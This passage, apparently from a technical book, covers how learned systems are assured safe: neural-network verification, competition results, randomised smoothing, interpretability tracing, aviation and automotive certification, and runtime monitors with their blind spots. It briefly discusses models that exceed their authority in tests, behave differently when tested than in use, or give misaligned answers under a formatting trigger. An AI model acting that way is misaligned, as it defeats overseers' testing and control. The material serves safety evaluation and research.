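A failed test also requires fewer assumptions to interpret than a clean one. If a model exceeds its authority in a test, it is capable of doing so, whether or not the test resembles ordinary use, and a handful of such cases can justify delaying release. If OpenAI retrains the model and the same tests then find nothing, the 3/*n* limit will still apply, and the model may still behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

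## Proof and inspection of trained networks

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, so the 3/*n* limit does not apply to it. *Formal verification* of a neural network is a proof that, for every input in a stated region, the output stays within stated bounds. If the bounds do not hold, the search for a proof may turn up a *counterexample*, an input from the region whose output falls outside them. Researchers also inspect networks by tracing the numbers inside them to find out why they give particular answers, and this does not require stating in advance what the answers should be.

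### A proof for two units

Most verification tools handle networks of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, so both units in the lane warning were ReLUs. A similar network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

output = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Suppose an engineer has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A million tests would be good evidence, but they would leave infinitely many pairs of inputs untested.

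The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of numbers. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ each lie between −1 and 1. Each unit therefore outputs between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the units as independent, although they can never both output 1.

Splitting the inputs into two cases fixes this. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the input (1, 0) would have been a counterexample, because its output is 1.

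A tighter bound can make the split unnecessary. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. If the engineer replaces both units with this line, the output is at most

(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because the inputs cancel out. The strongest current tools combine the two ideas. They use straight-line bounds where these are tight enough and split into cases where they are not.

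### Why the cases multiply

Once a tool fixes which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting 0), the network is a linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. The two-unit network has four, one of which is impossible because the units are never both on.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues tried to verify 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can be active or inactive in about 10^90 combinations, too many to test. The network takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, and selects one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". One property they tried to verify was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and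 approaching.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One run of the network is enough to check a counterexample, but finding one can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because a network can encode the puzzle.

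A network can encode a puzzle whose statements are true (1) or false (0) and must meet conditions such as "*a* or *b* is true, or *c* is false". The unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input *x*, which is 0 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and positive in between. The network then adds up all these numbers, and some input makes the total 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

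The theorem is about the worst case. Within a small region of inputs, many units of an ordinary network are always on or always off, so a verification tool does not have to consider both cases for them.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their tools in an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a good deal with the type of network:

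| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 (139 proved, 47 refuted) |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Limits on how the prediction responds to sensor readings | 62 of 62 (45 proved, 17 refuted) |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for a sentence and its variants | 1,080 of 1,080 (418 proved, 662 refuted) |
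| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same class after small changes to the pixels | 36 of 45 (all refuted) |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 of 18 (all proved) |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after changes of up to 1/255 per colour value | 123 of 200 (all proved) |

Verification has progressed most on ACAS Xu. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but three tools have now settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check. The 47 checks that refuted a property are also useful, because each gives engineers a specific encounter between two aircraft to examine.

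The overall figure of 94 per cent is weak evidence about networks in general, because the contestants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, settled 46 per cent of the tasks. The set of benchmarks also changes from year to year. The main track had 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 a year later.

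In 2025 the National Academies judged that formal methods cover only very restricted kinds of attack and do not scale to large, deep networks. The VGG-16 result contradicts part of the claim about size, although it consists of 18 proofs, each about one photograph and with a limit of 20 minutes. The judgement still holds for transformers. The two transformers in the contest have only two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, yet α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of their 200 tasks. The smallest language model in Baherwani and colleagues' study of attention has 14 million parameters, about 180 times as many as the contest transformers.

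The proofs are also still limited to small changes. The transformers take pictures with 3,072 colour values as input, and a change of 1/255 moves a value one shade up or down. A single proof therefore covers about 3^3,072 pictures (roughly 10^1,466), which is far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it succeed more often, but this makes it less accurate. One benchmark in the contest uses such networks to sort small colour pictures into ten classes. With changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 84 per cent of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent would stay correct. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design were 57 and 35 per cent. Across six networks, 5 per cent of the proof attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

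### Wrong verdicts and rounded numbers

Verification tools can have bugs. In the main track, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such verdict and the worst tool gave 955, which its developer attributes largely to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

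The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no equally simple check for a claimed proof. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT's results may be correct, but it gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere, and on a set of larger image networks it proved 35 properties while the winner proved 127. The designers of the transformer benchmark had already removed the images they could successfully attack, so a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

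Even a correct proof may not hold exactly for the network running on a real chip, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. The output of the two-unit network never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, but a larger network with the same limit could output 1.0000001 because of rounding.

In earlier years the organisers allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they ran every counterexample on one fixed software version, and accepted it over another tool's proof only if it broke the property with no tolerance allowed. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still turn out differently on other software. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding on ordinary processors. An engineer can also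 prove a stricter limit than she needs. If the car is safe at 1.5 and she proves a limit of 1, ordinary rounding errors in so small a network will not matter.

### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the inside of the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network *f* on all of them, and returns the most common answer. In the ideal version with unlimited copies, the smoothed classifier *g* is

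*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest P(*f*(*x* + ε) = *c*), where ε ~ N(0, σ²*I*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value. Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least *p*ₐ, and every other class has a probability of at most *p*ᵦ. Then *g* gives the same answer for every image within a distance *R* of the original, where

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

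The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If nothing is known about the other classes, setting *p*ᵦ to 1 − *p*ₐ simplifies the formula to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*ₐ).

Moving the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. The leading class loses the most probability if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its probability then falls from *p*ₐ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − *d*/σ), which reaches one half when *d* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*ₐ). Any other shape of region loses less, so the bound holds regardless of the network's internal structure.

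The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate *p*ₐ exactly for a large network, so the program has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as a stop sign. By the 3/*n* rule, *p*ₐ is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.75, or 0.69. With 100,000 copies and no exceptions, *R* rises only to 1.00. An unlucky sample can produce a radius that is too large, although researchers usually reduce this risk to one in 1,000.

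Smoothing works on large networks. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of their ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 0.5, using ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. The National Academies' remark about scaling therefore fits exact proofs better than this method. But a radius of 0.5 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, alters each one by about a third of a shade. The certificate also applies to the smoothed version, *g*, and not to *f*, so the product has to run *g*. A brake that reads 30 images a second and uses 1,000 noisy copies of each would have to run the network 30,000 times a second.

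### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof covers only the property that someone has stated. Engineers can state useful properties when the inputs are measurements, as in ACAS Xu. For networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, Collins Aerospace specified that a steady shift in a sensor reading must move the prediction in a consistent direction. For networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid, engineers can check whether the worst violation of a physical limit stays within a tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 such tasks in one benchmark.

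No one can write "a pedestrian is present" as a formula over pixels, so verification tools try to prove robustness to small changes instead. A person labels one photograph, and the tool tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from that photograph. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original, a proof would show only that it misses the pedestrian in all the similar images too.

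Researchers have found two ways to get closer to the real requirement. One is to use a second network to describe the scene. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include, a generator turns five numbers into an image of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the vehicle's distance, and the other four vary the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the tool tries to prove that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The property therefore refers to a vehicle rather than to pixels. But it covers only images that the generator can produce, and because the generator also learned from data, it can leave things out, as a simulator can.

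In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues state the property for the whole vehicle instead. Their example is a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top, with a network that estimates its position from images. The researchers record many runs and calculate a range for the probability of each size of error. They build a simplified model of the car that allows any probabilities within those ranges, and a program calculates the worst-case chance of success. Finally, they collect data in a new environment and estimate how likely it is that the model still fits. They might conclude with 90 per cent confidence that it does. If it does fit, the car's chance of success might be at least 95 per cent.

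This avoids having to define an image of a car on a hill. But the proof depends on statistics from recorded runs, and an engineer needs fresh data for every new environment.

Language is harder still. The sentence classifiers in the competition address two practical problems: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and handling medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated misspellings, paraphrases and other variants with the same meaning. A language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The tool then had to prove that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box.

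The box only roughly approximates the set of sentences with the same meaning. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it, and many points inside it may correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proof covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers. No such box can be drawn for a chatbot's own answers, because whether an answer is harmless depends on who asks and what they do with it, and nobody has a formula for that.

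### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Inspecting a trained network could help where nobody can state the property to be proved. Researchers have recovered the whole procedure that one network learned for modular addition, but they had to work it out by hand, and the task was small.

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, describes a method for tracing how larger language models produce their answers. The researchers train a *replacement model*, in which simpler parts imitate the blocks of ordinary units between a transformer's attention layers. These parts use many *features*, most of which are zero on any given prompt, and a person can often recognise what an active feature stands for. They then run a prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and show the results in a diagram called an attribution graph.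 To check the graph, they change a feature's strength inside the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The paper used an 18-layer language model, and the company also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the best-known example, the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between the ones for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step and had not simply stored the pair "Dallas, Austin". Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, also mentions the project's finding that Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

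The graphs leave a lot out. The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so a graph may describe a step that the original does not take. The replacement model also keeps the original's attention patterns, so the graph does not explain why the model drew on one word and not another. Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published when the company released its software, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

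In July 2026 another Anthropic team took a broader approach. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the team's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an internal pattern affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of rates of change.) If a pattern tends to make the word "fog" more likely later, the lens links that pattern to fog even when the model has not yet written the word.

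The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space. They compare it with the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a theory in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a plan to go shopping as an example of such activity in people. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describes the J-space as lying in a band of the model's middle layers. They wrote it while exchanging messages with one of the paper's authors, so it is not a fully independent check.

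For safety, what the lens can miss matters more than whether the comparison with the brain is apt. The lens is designed to detect content that a model is ready to express in words, and according to the workspace theory, most processing is not of that kind. Averaging can also hide a pattern that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, because its average effect may be near zero.

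### Inspection as safety evidence

Inspection can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. Those tests could not tell the two braking models apart, but anyone who reads the models' weights can see at once which one relies on closeness and which on brake lights. The National Academies recommend that engineers be able to see which parts of an image led to a classifier's answer, so that they can catch accidental correlations. A tester who sees that a bear detector relies on the bottom of the picture can discover that it is responding to snow, even if she never suspected it. She can then confirm the problem by changing the background, which the National Academies also suggest.

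Inspection might also help with models that behave differently in tests. If researchers can find the features that respond to signs of a test and turn them off, they can see whether the model still behaves well. That would be hard to learn from its answers alone.

The objection is that a partial explanation cannot show that a behaviour is absent. Suppose the two-unit network has a third unit:

output = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + 20 × ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.9)

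The new unit is active only when both inputs are close to 1, which is true of one input in 200. A researcher who traces the active units for 100 random inputs has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it active. Her explanation would then account fully for every output she examined, but at (1, 1) the network outputs 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.5.

The third unit is hard to miss in a network this small, because all the weights are visible. In a language model with billions of parameters, what researchers find depends on which prompts they choose to trace. Dubiński and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers mainly when the prompt asked for Python formatting, so a trace of its answers to the standard questions could easily have missed the cause of the misaligned ones.

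A more complete explanation would answer the objection, but researchers have come close to one only in small cases such as the modular addition network. That network has so few possible inputs that testing them all would be enough to rule out a wrong answer.

A verification tool would find the flaw in the three-unit network immediately, because someone has stated the limit of 1.5 and the tool considers every input. Developers have no such limit to give the tool for a chatbot. If a trace reveals a harmful mechanism, and changing that mechanism changes the answers, developers have a good reason to withhold the model. If the traces reveal no such mechanism, the developers' confidence should depend on how much of the model's computation the traces covered, which is still a small part for large models.

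## How regulators and developers decide that a learned system is safe enough

Testing, proof and inspection all leave gaps when a learned model is large, but regulators still have to approve or refuse products that contain one. This conflict is easiest to see in civil aviation, because its software rules are among the strictest of any industry and learned models fit them badly.

### From requirement to code to test

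Developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard called ED-12C in Europe. For a system that warns pilots when they fly low with the wheels up, engineers write a high-level requirement such as "The software shall switch on the gear warning within half a second when the height is below 300 m and the wheels are up." They refine this into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, such as "if height < 300 and wheels = up, set warning to 1". A programmer turns each of these into code. Testers then derive test cases from the requirements, such as heights of 299 m and 301 m, each with the wheels up and with the wheels down.

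The team records every link between these steps, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to the reason for it. The amount of checking depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 for level D software, whose failure would only slightly increase the crew's work.

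Engineers can write a high-level requirement for a network that finds the runway in camera images, but they cannot write a low-level requirement for an individual weight. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, places the break between these two levels because the machine develops the low-level design.

The program that multiplies pixels by weights is ordinary software, and the aviation software standard DO-178C is well suited to showing that it multiplies correctly, but not that training produced suitable weights. Regulators accept that they need something new for this. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* also calls the regulator's existing specifications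 for small aeroplanes inadequate.

### A second V for data and training

Engineers draw the ordinary development process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

For the runway network, engineers would first state how accurately it must locate the runway and in which conditions, such as rain or dusk. They would then write requirements for the data, check that the images cover those conditions and have correct labels, and keep the training, tuning and test images apart. After training, they would measure the network's accuracy on the test images and check how small disturbances affect it. Finally, they would transfer it to the aircraft's computer and check that it behaves as it did before.

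EASA calls this work *learning assurance*. One of its objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, is a measurable bound on generalisation. A standard bound for *n* independent test images is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

where δ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound false. If the network misplaces the runway in 1 per cent of 10,000 test images and δ is 0.05, the square root is 0.012. Engineers can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at most 2.2 per cent. Like the 3/*n* rule, the bound does not cover conditions missing from the test, such as an airport whose runway looks unlike any in the images.

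The check after transfer is necessary because an aircraft's computer may store numbers with fewer digits than the one used for training. For example, rounding the three-parameter brake's weights from −0.11 and 0.19 to −0.1 and 0.2 moves its braking point at 20 m/s from 40 m to 46 m. The draft aviation standard leaves DO-178C unchanged, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers cannot detect such a change by checking each item of software separately. They have to compare the trained model with the installed one after putting the whole system together.

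The W-shaped process also restores some traceability. Developers record which data and which training run produced each version, so after a failure at one airport an investigator can check whether the training images included similar runways. This may uncover a gap to fill, but if the images did include similar runways, the records won't explain why the network went wrong.

### Judging the process or the finished model

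The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes general standards before it approves applications. It published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and a longer version in 2024. At first, it will accept only models trained by supervised learning before use, and it will not allow them in systems at assurance levels A and B, where a failure could kill people.

The FAA has not written detailed certification rules for machine learning and works case by case. When a company proposes a product, the agency settles each new question with that company in a document called an issue paper. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts of any kind in late September 2026.

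The two agencies also emphasise different evidence. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for measurable properties of the finished model and show that it meets them. These properties include its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs and how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Applicants also have to show that the data cover all valid inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the joint standard the industry is writing concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed model.

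The FAA has a strong argument against approving a learned system on the basis of its development process alone. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with the same process and data, but the copies' performance on pixelated images varied considerably. An inspector who checked only the process would have approved all 50 despite those differences.

Knowing how a system was developed can reveal problems that tests miss. If a reviewer learns that every training image shows a dry runway, she can refuse approval for wet ones. A test set from the same collection would not reveal the problem. In practice the approaches overlap, since EASA also expects tests of the finished model on independent data, and the FAA's first applicant had to describe its data and training.

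Manufacturers want to avoid preparing two sets of evidence. AIA, the American aerospace manufacturers' association, argues that regulators should start small and add rules only where they have found a gap. Both agencies already say there is a gap in tracing weights to requirements.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

An airliner's best altitude changes during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and the winds shift. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a computationally demanding algorithm. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, the function is at design assurance level D.

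Collins sent the FAA a white paper that described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and procedure, and the test results. They agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its minimum equipment standards. Although the network was only one part of the software, the FAA did not treat it more leniently. The issue paper establishes how Collins may show compliance but does not approve a particular product.

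Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that novel learning algorithms can pass under existing processes. That is true in this case, but the case was favourable because a slow algorithm already computed the right answer. Developers in that position can generate as many correctly labelled examples as they like and compare the network with the algorithm on any input. If such an adviser had five numerical inputs, a computer could check every combination of 20 values of each, or 3.2 million cases. Developers can't test a network that finds runways in photographs this way, because no existing algorithm supplies the right answers.

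A mistake by the adviser also does little harm. If the network suggests a wasteful altitude, the pilot can ignore it, and if she follows it, the flight burns more fuel. Pilots are a weaker safeguard when they have only seconds to decide. EASA (2026) warned Asian and Pacific regulators that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough alone.

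EASA classifies AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, objects to this progression toward autonomy. It wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers, and considers systems whose workings nobody can follow unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control.

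### Rules still in draft

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. If both regulators adopt it, a manufacturer could follow one process in the US and Europe, as it does with DO-178C. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

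The first edition will cover only models that developers train with labelled examples and then freeze, and only at levels C and D. The limits in the table are for large airliners and apply to a failure whatever its cause, because DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. The hours come from the 3/*n* rule.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Hours without a failure to show this by testing | Draft ED-324 |
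|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | Excluded |
| B | Death or serious injury of a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Excluded |
| C | Much higher workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Covered |
| D | Slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Covered |

EASA says its draft excludes levels A and B because experience and accepted methods are lacking. The table suggests another reason, which is that testing alone stops being practical at roughly that point. A hundred computers can run 300,000 hours of tests in about four months, but they would need 34 years to run 30 million hours.

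EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and it bars learning during operation.

Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that the agency's responses were still pending. A second proposal is to connect this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal when the consultation opened, but it had not appeared by September.

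EASA has developed its guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026, the agency released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3 systems, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Until binding rules exist, EASA can handle an application by writing special conditions for that project.

### A monitor and a simpler fallback

Engineers can also design a system so that its safety does not depend on the learned model. In the *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simpler, verified one is kept as a backup. A monitor switches control between them. Aviation engineers call this kind of design *runtime assurance*.

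A delivery drone, for example, might have to stay below 120 m while an unverified neural network chooses its climb rate. The fallback controller levels the drone off, reducing its climb rate by 2 m/s every second. The monitor reads the altitude *h* and the climb rate *v*, and needs up to half a second to hand over. During that time the network might still be accelerating the drone upwards, by up to 2 m/s². The monitor therefore has to switch as soon as

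*h* + *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*a* ≥ 120 m

where *a* is 2 m/s² and *t* is 0.5 s. The second and third terms are the height the drone may gain during the handover, and the last is the height it gains while levelling off. At a climb rate of 6 m/s, these terms add up to 3 + 0.25 + 12.25 = 15.5 m, so the monitor switches at 104.5 m. At 1 m/s they add up to 1.75 m, and the network can keep control up to 118.25 m.

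An engineer who forgets that the drone may accelerate during the handover would calculate 12 m instead of 15.5 m and set the switch at 108 m. The drone could then reach 123.5 m.

If the calculation is right, the limit holds whatever the network outputs, even on inputs nobody foresaw. Engineers need to verify only the altimeter, a line of arithmetic and a simple controller, and DO-178C suits all of these. Since 2014, US F-16 fighters have carried a similar system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In that system, the human pilot takes the place of the unverified controller.

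The protection reduces performance somewhat. If the fallback could slow the climb by only 1 m/s every second, the monitor would have to take over at about 92 m instead of 104.5 m. The monitor also enforces only the height limit, so the network could still fly the drone into a tree at a height of 10 m.

Manufacturers would like to assign a network a lower assurance level when a monitor watches it, since that would save work. EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system, so manufacturers would have to justify it by what the monitor does. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which assessed runtime assurance among other methods, recommends further research on real-time monitoring and new AI-specific standards.

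### What the monitor cannot see

The drone's monitor is simple because a pressure sensor measures altitude. No sensor directly measures whether a pedestrian is ahead, so a monitor for that has to interpret images or radar echoes. If it uses a second neural network to do this, engineers have to show that this network is safe too.

Two networks are better than one if they fail on different images. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss one pedestrian in a million. But fog and dark clothing make pedestrians harder for both to detect. If the second network misses half of the pedestrians the first misses, both miss one in 2,000. Separately written programs have this weakness too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far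 more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A monitor can instead watch for images unlike the training data and hand over when it finds one. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, discusses this method for a network that looks for other aircraft. The monitor misses objects whose distinguishing features the network never learned to represent, such as the horse that looked like a car. It can also raise too many alarms. If it wrongly flags one ordinary image in 1,000 from a camera that takes 30 images a second, it will trigger 108 handovers an hour.

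The architecture also needs a safe state to fall back to. A delivery robot on a pavement can stop, but a car that stops in a motorway tunnel creates a new danger, and an aircraft can't stop at all. For a network that reads X-rays, the natural fallback is a radiologist, who needs time and may be busy with another patient. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a refusal may harm someone who needs first-aid instructions, and the monitor can't identify dangerous answers with a simple calculation.

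### Safety cases for cars

Car makers cannot restrict learned models to minor functions if they want to build self-driving cars. The industry's standards therefore focus on the manufacturer's argument that the whole vehicle is safe.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends two older standards to machine learning. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component, set requirements for its data, test the component, monitor it in use and assemble the results into an argument that it is safe enough.

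UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, a written argument that the product is acceptably safe. The standard provides long lists of hazards for the case to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no test mileage or pass mark. This flexibility suits a new technology, but it also allows two manufacturers to follow UL 4600 and choose very different levels of acceptable risk.

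In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), a six-stage method for writing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Engineers define the component's role in the system, set its safety requirements, and then address data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage they fill in a template that links a claim to the evidence for it.

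An automatic brake that uses a camera shows how this can expose a weak argument. Suppose hazard analysis leads to a requirement that the car miss no more than one pedestrian in 5,000. The network misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of images, but the brake uses three images taken half a second apart and comes on if the network detects a pedestrian in any of them. Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.05³, or one in 8,000, which seems to meet the requirement.

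The calculation assumes that the three misses are independent, so the safety case needs to state this as a separate claim and give evidence for it. To support that claim, the engineers check sequences of images in their recordings and find that after a miss, the network misses the same pedestrian in the next image half of the time. The chance of three misses is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 80. A test of accuracy on single images would not have revealed this problem.

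A safety case can also end up only confirming what its writers already believe. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The people who wrote that case could inspect every pipe and cable in the aircraft, whereas much of the safety argument for a learned component depends on statistics and on choices about data. Independent reviewers with a reason to look for mistakes are therefore even more important for learned components.

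### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method, and states do not have to publish their findings. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

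Reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. For artillery, they can use the measured scatter of the shells. If half the shells land within 50 m of the aiming point, a commander can work out which targets are too close to a village. For a learned model that picks out targets in camera images, the corresponding measure is its error rate, which varies with the terrain and the weather. It also depends on the enemy, who has an incentive to produce images unlike those in the test.

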